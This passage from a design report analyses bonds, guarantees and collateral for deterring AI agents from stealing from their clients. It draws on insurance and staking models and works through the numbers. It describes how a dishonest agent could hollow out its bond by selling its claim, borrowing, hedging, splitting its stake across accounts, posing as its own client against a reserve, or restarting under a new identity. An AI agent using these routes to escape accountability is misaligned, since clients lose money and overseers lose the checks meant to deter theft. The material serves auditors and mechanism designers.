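| 4 weeks | $123 | $58 |
| 13 weeks | $400 | $100 |

Guarantees therefore suit long jobs and agents with high returns. Over four weeks, an agent that earns less than about 19% a year would do better to post its own bond. The guarantee is worth more if many claims come from mistakes, since an honest agent that posts its own bond bears that risk too. If the whole 1% were mistaken forfeitures, posting its own bond would cost the agent earning 40% an average of $163.

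A guarantor could charge less if it did not have to set aside $4,000 for every agent. If it held a shared reserve of $40,000 for 100 agents, the capital cost would fall from about $18 to $2 per bond. The reserve would cover ten claims, while the guarantor expects one. But if all 100 agents ran on the same language model and failed in the same way, the claims would total $400,000.

### The agent's own exposure under a guarantee

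With a full guarantee, the agent loses nothing if the bond is forfeited. It has already paid the $58 and cannot get it back by behaving well. If it stole $2,000, it would gain the full $2,000, even though the client sees a $4,000 bond.

This also undermines the $58 premium, which assumes a 1% claim rate. That rate fits a market in which one agent in 50 steals and watchers catch half of the thefts. If every agent stole once it had a guarantee, the claim rate would be 50% and the premium about $2,020, more than the theft is worth. A guarantor can charge $58 only if something else keeps most agents honest.

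*Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2025) models a market in which insurers, which may themselves be AI agents, post stake on behalf of working agents. In return, the insurers collect premiums and get access to the agents' private logs. A client who suffers a loss files a claim, and if the insurer refuses to pay, both sides post bonds and a verifier decides.

Hu and Chen prove that honest behavior is an equilibrium under three conditions. A client with a valid claim must find it worthwhile to pursue it, and the insurer's stake must cover the client's loss. The condition that deters the agent is

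*S* + *V* > *G*,

where *S* is a deductible that the agent posts and can lose, *V* is the value of its future business, including its ability to get insurance, and *G* is its gain from cheating. The insurer's stake does not appear in this condition at all. It pays the client, while the deductible and the future business do the deterring.

In their model, misconduct always comes to light and the verifier never makes a mistake. If watchers catch only half of all thefts, the deductible and the future business must together be worth twice the gain, or $4,000 in the example. An agent with no future business would then need a $4,000 deductible, and the guarantee would save it nothing.

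If the future business is worth $2,500, a deductible of $1,500 is enough. Locking up $1,500 for four weeks costs the 40% agent about $46, and a guarantee for the other $2,500 costs about $37. The total of $83 is still a third less than the cost of a full bond.

A guarantor could also raise the agent's later premiums or refuse to cover it again. This is a weak threat if clients would still accept the agent's own bond. Losing access to guarantees would raise the agent's cost per four-week job from $58 to $123, an increase of about $65. An agent that earns 40% on its money would value even a permanent loss of access at only about $2,100 today. Higher premiums could not cost it more than that, because it would switch to its own bond. Exclusion is a much stronger threat if clients refuse to hire any agent without a guarantor, but it fails if the agent can easily return under a new name.

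Traditional sureties deal with the problem by making the contractor promise to repay them after a claim. The same promise works for a developer with assets and a legal name, and it gives the developer a reason to control the agent. If the agent is anonymous, the guarantor has to hold a deposit instead.

### What guarantors can do that clients cannot

The best argument for guarantors is that they have money at risk and a reason to use it carefully. If better monitoring cut the claim rate from 1% to 0.5%, a guarantor would save $20 on each four-week bond. One client would be unlikely to audit an agent to save $20, but a guarantor covering 500 similar agents would save $10,000 and could afford to build proper tests.

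Hu and Chen expect insurers to specialize. One might test how easily strangers can trick an agent's language model, and another might check the limits on the agent's wallet. A third could rely on their findings and post the final bond. An agent that needs cover would let insurers read its logs, so it would not have to make private data public. Hu and Chen suggest protecting the logs with secure hardware, though they warn that such hardware also has flaws.

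Screening also keeps honest agents buying guarantees. If a guarantor cannot tell honest agents from thieves and charges them all the same, its break-even premium rises above $123 once more than about one agent in 19 steals. Honest agents would then post their own bonds, leaving the guarantor with the thieves.

However, a guarantor's interests differ from the client's. If an agent could do $50,000 of damage, the guarantor would still lose only $4,000 and would monitor only as much as that loss justifies. It also saves money whenever a valid claim fails, and it may hold the logs that would prove the claim. In Hu and Chen's model, an insurer pays valid claims because it would otherwise lose the dispute, its dispute bond and some of its reputation, but this assumes the verifier is always right.

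*Insured Agents* is a design pattern with a mathematical proof, and Hu and Chen leave the insurance problems of careless agents and risky customers for further research. Recourse, by Bindschaedler and colleagues, is a little further along. It allows a third-party surety to post the bond and is deployed on a public test network. A surety could compensate clients just as an operator could, so their results on uncompensated harm provide little evidence about whether an agent with a surety would behave worse.

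*Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, an open-source specification for handling escrow, collateral, claims and repayments. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Researchers Propose Agentic Risk Standard For AI Agent Transactions*, the system reduced users' losses by 24% to 61% in a simulation of 5,000 episodes, depending on pricing and how well underwriters estimated risk. Collateral that the agent's side stood to lose separately deterred 15% to 20% of risky transactions. Underwriting can evidently help users in such a model, but the deterrence came from the collateral.

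### Requiring collateral on the agent's own key

Bittensor is a network in which computers called miners earn tokens by supplying AI services. Bittensor's *Registration collateral* explains that each subnet, a separate market within the network, can lock part of a miner's registration price as collateral on the key that identifies the miner. Only the key's owner can add collateral, so a guarantor cannot, and stake on the owner's other keys does not count. The feature is in the network's software but is off by default.

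A miner recovers the collateral only by earning rewards. If the validators that score its work decide it is cheating, they stop scoring it, its rewards end, and the remaining collateral stays frozen. They can reverse a mistake by scoring the miner again. Nobody receives the frozen collateral, so nobody profits from a false accusation, but a customer who suffered a loss gets no compensation.

The guide claims more for this design than its own numbers support. In one example, registration costs 10 tokens and a miner uses a reckless trading strategy that scores well for months before it collapses. If the subnet destroys the whole registration price, a miner that earns 80 tokens before the collapse makes a profit of 70. The guide recommends locking 9 of the 10 tokens instead and releasing 0.2 for each token the miner earns. But the miner would recover all 9 after earning 45 tokens, so its profit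 would rise to 79.

The collateral helps only if it lets the subnet charge much more for registration. If registration cost 100 tokens on the same terms, the reckless miner would recover 16 tokens of collateral and lose 4 overall. An honest miner would recover 90 of its 100 tokens, but it would have to earn 450 first.

Bittensor can check that the key's owner posted the collateral, but not where the owner got the money. A miner could borrow the money from a sponsor through a private agreement. If the miner cheated and never repaid the loan, the sponsor would bear the loss, as if it had posted the collateral itself.

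## Designing a bond that keeps capital in use and the loss with the agent

Most ways of making a bond cheaper for an honest agent also reduce what a dishonest one would lose. A designer can track both effects by working in a fixed order: decide how much the agent must stand to lose, price the lock-up, choose the collateral, recompute the agent's exposure after every permitted reuse, set the release date, and monitor the result.

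### How much the agent must stand to lose

The agent must have at least *G*/(*ps*) at risk, where *G* is the gain from cheating, *p* is the chance of detection, and *s* is the share of the amount at risk that a caught agent forfeits. For a16z crypto, *G* covers everything an attacker could earn, including profits from derivatives.

Reducing *G* is often cheaper than demanding a larger bond. One method, which a16z crypto mentions, is a circuit breaker that limits how much money can move in a given period. In the earlier example of a $2,000 theft that watchers catch half the time, the agent must stand to lose $4,000. If the client instead hands over $500 at a time and checks the work before each new payment, the agent needs to stand to lose only $1,000. This assumes that each check still catches half of all thefts and that the job ends when a theft is first caught. For an agent that earns 40%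 a year on its capital, locking up $1,000 for four weeks costs $31, compared with $123 for $4,000.

A bond that covers a long series of small tasks may need to be larger if the agent loses only part of it for each offense. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, study services that run AI models for clients. A provider can save money by secretly using a cheaper model, and the service rechecks a random sample of answers. If each failed check costs the provider a fifth of its remaining stake, each penalty is smaller than the last. The saving from cheating stays the same, so a stake just large enough to deter the first offense will not deter later ones.

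To make constant cheating unprofitable, the stake has to exceed the usual minimum by a factor of at least

1 + δ*ps*/(1 − δ),

where δ is roughly the chance that the provider will still be working for the service a day later. With δ at 95%, a 1% chance of a check and a 20% penalty, the stake must be 3.8% larger. With a 50% chance and a 50% penalty, it must be almost six times as large. Shang and colleagues estimate that constant cheating would raise profits by 1.5% to 8.2% at three existing services, if their stakes only just met the usual minimum.

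Taking the whole bond for a proven theft solves this problem. For smaller offenses, the contract can make the agent top up its bond before it continues. Lido's *Community Staking Module Overview* describes a similar rule, under which an operator's new rewards go first toward restoring its bond.

### Pricing the lock-up and choosing the collateral

The agent's margin on the job has to cover the lock-up cost, *B*(*r* − *y*)*T*. If the margin is too small, the designer should shorten the job or improve detection rather than shrink the bond, because a smaller bond would no longer deter theft.

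Large bonds can exclude agents whose capital is expensive. Ruan and Zhang warn that AgentCity's $376,000 stake for a $100,000 task could leave most high-risk work to well-capitalized agents. They suggest that smaller agents could pool their stakes and share any slashing. Pooling would help them afford the stake but weaken the deterrent. If ten agents shared the loss equally, one that cheated would lose only about $37,600.

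Collateral that earns interest is better than idle cash if the client can accept its risks. Lido's *Bond & Key Management* explains that operators can withdraw the staking rewards on their bond only when the bond exceeds the required minimum. An AI agent could collect its interest on the same terms. If the client's losses would be in dollars, a bond in ether needs a margin in case ether's price falls. To be worth $4,000 after a 30% fall, the bond has to start at about $5,700.

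*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could deposit computing time or credits for running AI models. Losing these would probably matter to an agent, but it also couldn't use them during the lock-up, so they may be no cheaper to post than cash. Credits can also expire, and a client that receives them may have no use for them. Their main advantage is that the issuer can make them impossible to resell.

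### What each arrangement costs and leaves at risk

The table compares arrangements for an agent that earns 40% a year on its capital and posts a $4,000 bond for four weeks. The agent could gain $2,000 by stealing from its client. Watchers would catch the theft half the time, and the agent would then forfeit the whole bond. The loans are for 75% of the bond, at 5% annual interest.

| Arrangement | Lock-up cost | Most the agent can lose | Average profit from stealing |
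|---|---|---|---|
| Idle cash | $123 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Bond that earns 3% a year | $114 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Idle cash, locked for only two weeks | $62 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Sale of 92.5% of the claim at full price | $9 | $300 | $1,850 |
| Non-recourse loan | $42 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Loan with recourse that the lender can enforce | $42 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Idle cash pledged to three such jobs | $123, or $41 per job | $4,000 | $2,500 to $4,000 |

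At a profit of $0, the bond is only just large enough, so a careful designer would add a margin for the delayed refund and for errors in *G* and *p*. Selling 92.5% of the bond leaves the agent with 7.5%, the same ratio Lido requires between a community operator's bond and the stake it manages.

An agent that pledges one bond to three jobs can gain $6,000 by stealing on all three and lose at most $4,000. Its average loss is $3,500 if watchers catch each theft independently, and $2,000 if they catch either all three or none.

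### Why selling the claim does not make deterrence cheaper

If the agent sells a share *x* of its claim at full price, its exposure drops to (1 − *x*)*B* and its lock-up cost to (1 − *x*)*B*(*r* − *y*)*T*. The cost per dollar of exposure is therefore

(1 − *x*)*B*(*r* − *y*)*T* / ((1 − *x*)*B*) = (*r* − *y*)*T*,

whatever share the agent sells. For the 40% agent with idle cash locked for four weeks, this is about 3.1 cents per dollar. Selling 92.5% of the claim reduces both the cost and the exposure by 92.5%.

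The client would have to demand a bond of $53,333 to restore an exposure of $4,000 if the agent could still sell 92.5% of the bond. The agent would sell $49,333, keep $4,000, and pay the same $123 as before. Any discount on the sale would make this arrangement worse than posting $4,000 in cash. Even at stETH's average discount of 0.12%, the agent would lose another $59.

Non-recourse borrowing is more expensive still, because the agent also pays interest. If the agent can borrow 75% of its bond, restoring the $4,000 exposure costs it $169. If the only thing an agent can lose is money that it has locked up, the lock-up cost of deterring it is at least

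*G*(*r* − *y*)*T*/(*ps*).

A yield on the collateral can make deterrence cheaper, because it reduces *r* − *y* in the formula without reducing the agent's exposure. But if the client pays that yield from its own funds, the cost only moves from the agent to the client.

A shorter lock reduces *T*. It may also reduce *p* by giving watchers less time. The total cost still falls as long as *p* falls by a smaller percentage than *T*. Halving the lock to two weeks would save money even if the chance of detection dropped from 50% to 40%. The agent would then need a $5,000 bond, which would cost it $77.

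Recourse puts assets at risk without locking them up. A court can seize equipment or a bank balance that a company has been using, whereas a smart contract can take only what it holds. An agent whose owner signs for a $3,000 loan can therefore use the money while its owner still has $4,000 to lose. If the lender required another $3,000 in a locked account as security, the saving would disappear.

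As with restaking, sharing one bond among several jobs can also save money if watchers catch thefts independently.

### Recomputing exposure after every reuse

When the agent would forfeit the whole bond, its retained exposure is

*B* − *C* − *L* − *H*,

where *C* is the part of the claim that belongs to someone else, *L* is what the agent has borrowed against the rest without recourse, and *H* is what hedges or guarantees would pay it. Suppose an agent with a $4,000 bond sells $1,000 of its claim, borrows $1,500 against the rest and buys $500 of insurance. Each step may look modest, but together they leave the agent with only $1,000 to lose. Limits should therefore apply to the total. The designer then has to compare that total with the agent's possible gains from every job that the bond backs at the same time.

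US financial regulation has a close precedent. A sponsor, the firm that packages loans into securities for investors, often has to keep part of the credit risk. Under eCFR's *Transfer of Risk Retention*, the sponsor may not sell that share to outsiders, hedge its credit risk, or pledge it for a loan that lacks full recourse. The ban on hedging and pledging also covers the sponsor's affiliates, so the sponsor cannot avoid it through a sister company.

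A sponsor may hedge against changes in interest rates or exchange rates. It may also trade an index that includes its own securities, if those from the deal in question make up at most 10% of the index and those from all its deals at most 20%. A bond contract could likewise forbid an agent to hedge the risk of forfeiture but let it hedge the price of ether, since a hedge that pays the same whether or not the agent cheats does not weaken the deterrent.

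### Setting the release date

The agent should get its bond back only after the challenge window and any dispute have ended, rather than on a fixed date, because a dispute may run past that date. According to Lido's *Join CSM*, a community operator can reclaim or reuse its bond only after its validator has exited and the operator has covered all losses.

Restrictions on selling and hedging must last as long as the agent can still forfeit the bond. Otherwise the agent could sell its claim while a client was still checking the work. The US rules allow most sponsors to sell or hedge once at least two years have passed and both the loans and the securities backed by them have shrunk to a third of their original balance.

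A bond could also shrink in stages as the agent's opportunities to steal run out. Suppose the job has four equal parts, the agent could steal $500 from each, and the challenge window for one part closes at the end of each week. The contract could then return $1,000 of the $4,000 bond every week. The amount locked up would average $2,500, and the total cost would fall from $123 to $77. The schedule should depend on how much the agent could still gain, since an agent that receives most of the client's money in the last week needs its full bond until the end.

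### Remedies, and how an agent might avoid them

Dordal i Carreras and colleagues list tools besides collateral, including choosing operators more carefully, increasing what an attacker stands to lose, and setting aside reserves to cover losses.

For AI agents, all of these have to work even when one agent controls many accounts. A smart contract can check which account owns a token, but not who controls the account. The safest approach is to assume that the agent has already done whatever the contracts allow. An auditor would treat every transferable claim as sold, and every public contract that pays out on a forfeiture as owned by the agent. This gives a minimum for the agent's exposure without identifying its accounts, though it leaves out private deals.

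The most useful remedy is for the agent to hold a first-loss share of the bond that it cannot transfer. If a client wants $10,000 of protection but $4,000 is enough to deter theft, the agent can post $4,000 and outside investors can supply the other $6,000 for a fee. This cuts the agent's lock-up cost from $308 to $123. The agent's share has to absorb losses first, because if a $4,000 penalty were split in proportion to contributions, the agent would lose only $1,600.

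An agent could get around the restriction on transfers by having a second smart contract post the bond and selling shares in that contract, or by selling the key to the account. An auditor can check whether the bond contract allows transfers and whether the account that posted the bond is a contract with several owners, but not whether the agent has privately promised to hand over the refund. Such a promise would be hard to sell, though, because the buyer has to trust the agent not to steal from the client and then to pass on the money.

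**Unique allocation.** Requiring a separate $4,000 for each job raises the cost of three jobs from $123 to $369. An auditor can easily confirm that the total assigned to jobs does not exceed the bond. But the agent might pledge a receipt for the same bond on another blockchain, so the receipt should not be transferable.

Splitting a stake among accounts can also reduce penalties. In an example from *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (2025), an operator with a stake of 1.5 loses 1.33 after an attack. If it divides the stake among three accounts, it loses 0.99 in total, because the penalty formula leaves each account with about 0.17. A penalty that takes the same percentage from every account gives the agent no reason to split its stake.

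Lido attaches the bond to the operator instead of to each validator. In an early design post, Lido acknowledged that no bond is certain to cover every loss and argued that combining an operator's bonds would leave fewer losses uncovered. One $12,000 bond behind three jobs could protect an AI agent's clients in the same way, as long as the contract checks the total before the agent accepts a fourth.

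**Limits on borrowing and hedging.** Banning the non-recourse loan in the example costs the agent $81, the difference between $123 and $42. An auditor can check whether the agent has deposited its receipt with a public lending service and how much it owes there. A private loan is harder to detect, but it weakens the bond only if the agent's repayment depends on getting the refund.

Hedges are harder to control because they can exist outside the bond contract. *Split the Yield, Share the Risk* (2025) describes how the holder of a liquid staking token can insure against slashing with tokens that another contract splits off from it. An agent could buy such protection using a second account. The auditor would not know who owned that account, but could add up what all public contracts would pay if the agent forfeited its bond. If the total were $500, the agent could not have hedged more than $500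 through those contracts.

A ban on hedging also prevents honest agents from insuring against mistaken forfeitures, so it should come with a way to appeal.

**Screening operators** takes time and excludes newcomers, but it can make the other remedies enforceable. An owner identified by legal name can sign a statement that nobody has sold or hedged the bond, and a client can sue if it is false. Ruan and Zhang propose tying every agent to a responsible human owner. Since the named owner could be a paid stand-in, an auditor should check whether that person controls the agent's software and has assets to lose.

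The Defiant's *Lido Unveils Curated Module v2 in Ethereum Staking Overhaul* reports that a new version of Lido's system requires bonds from vetted operators too. These operators secured about 90% of the ether in Lido's core system as of July 2026. According to Lido's *Curated Module v2 Overview*, one operator can run several sub-operators with separate bonds. Because Lido knows who owns each sub-operator, an auditor can add up the bonds that belong to one owner. This would be much harder with anonymous agents.

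**Reserves.** A $2,000 reserve costs only about $9 for four weeks if its owner's capital costs 6% a year. It can compensate a client but does not deter the agent. It can also enable fraud, because an agent with several accounts could pose as its own client, send itself $2,000, report the money stolen and collect $2,000 from the reserve. If it had only $300 left at risk in its bond, it would forfeit that and still make $1,700. An auditor should look for payments between the client's and the agent's accounts. The contract can also limit each payout to what the agent itself forfeits.

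When a penalty exceeds a community operator's bond, Lido records the difference as a debt and recovers it from the operator's later rewards and deposits. Applying the same rule to agents would add nothing to the lock-up cost, but an agent will repay the debt only if its existing identity is worth more than the debt plus what it would gain by starting again. If a new identity costs a few cents and attracts clients quickly, the debt is nearly worthless. An auditor can check how long new agents take to win work and whether earlier debtors repaid.

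Erasing a dishonest agent's reputation is another penalty that ties up no capital. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, this penalty generally makes cheating less attractive, so a marketplace should prevent a cheat from moving its good record to another account.

### What to monitor

The number of jobs or clients a bond covers is a poor measure of how well it protects them. For restaking pools, Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing four figures: the capital, the total of all pledges, the ratio of pledges to capital, and the effective breadth, which is the number of equal pledges that would be as concentrated as the actual ones. A $4,000 bond pledged in full to three jobs has $12,000 of pledges, a ratio of 3 and an effective breadth of 3. A $12,000 bond divided into pledges of $8,000, $2,000 and $2,000 has a ratio of 1 and an effective breadth of only 2.

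The second bond is less evenly spread, but no dollar in it backs more than one job. An auditor of AI agents should add each agent's retained exposure to the list, because none of the four figures shows whether the agent has sold its claim or borrowed against it. The auditor should also note which jobs depend on the same language model.

In the model by Gatta and colleagues, agents that always stay honest tend to put in less effort as their reputation score rises and more as their track record gets longer. Highly rated agents with short records may therefore deserve the most attention in quality inspections.

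The contract should recompute exposure before each new job and whenever it detects that the agent has moved a claim or taken out a loan. If the bond is in ether, the contract should also track ether's price. In US securitization, a sponsor can let the lender that made the loans hold part of the required share, but the sponsor must monitor that lender and promptly tell investors if it breaks the rules. Whoever manages an agent's bond could have the same duty to the agent's clients.

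When exposure falls below the minimum, the contract should stop the agent from taking new jobs. Lido does something similar by withholding deposits from validators without enough bond and asking those already running to exit. But if the bond has lost value only because ether has fallen, the agent has done nothing wrong and should get time to top up before it loses its current jobs.
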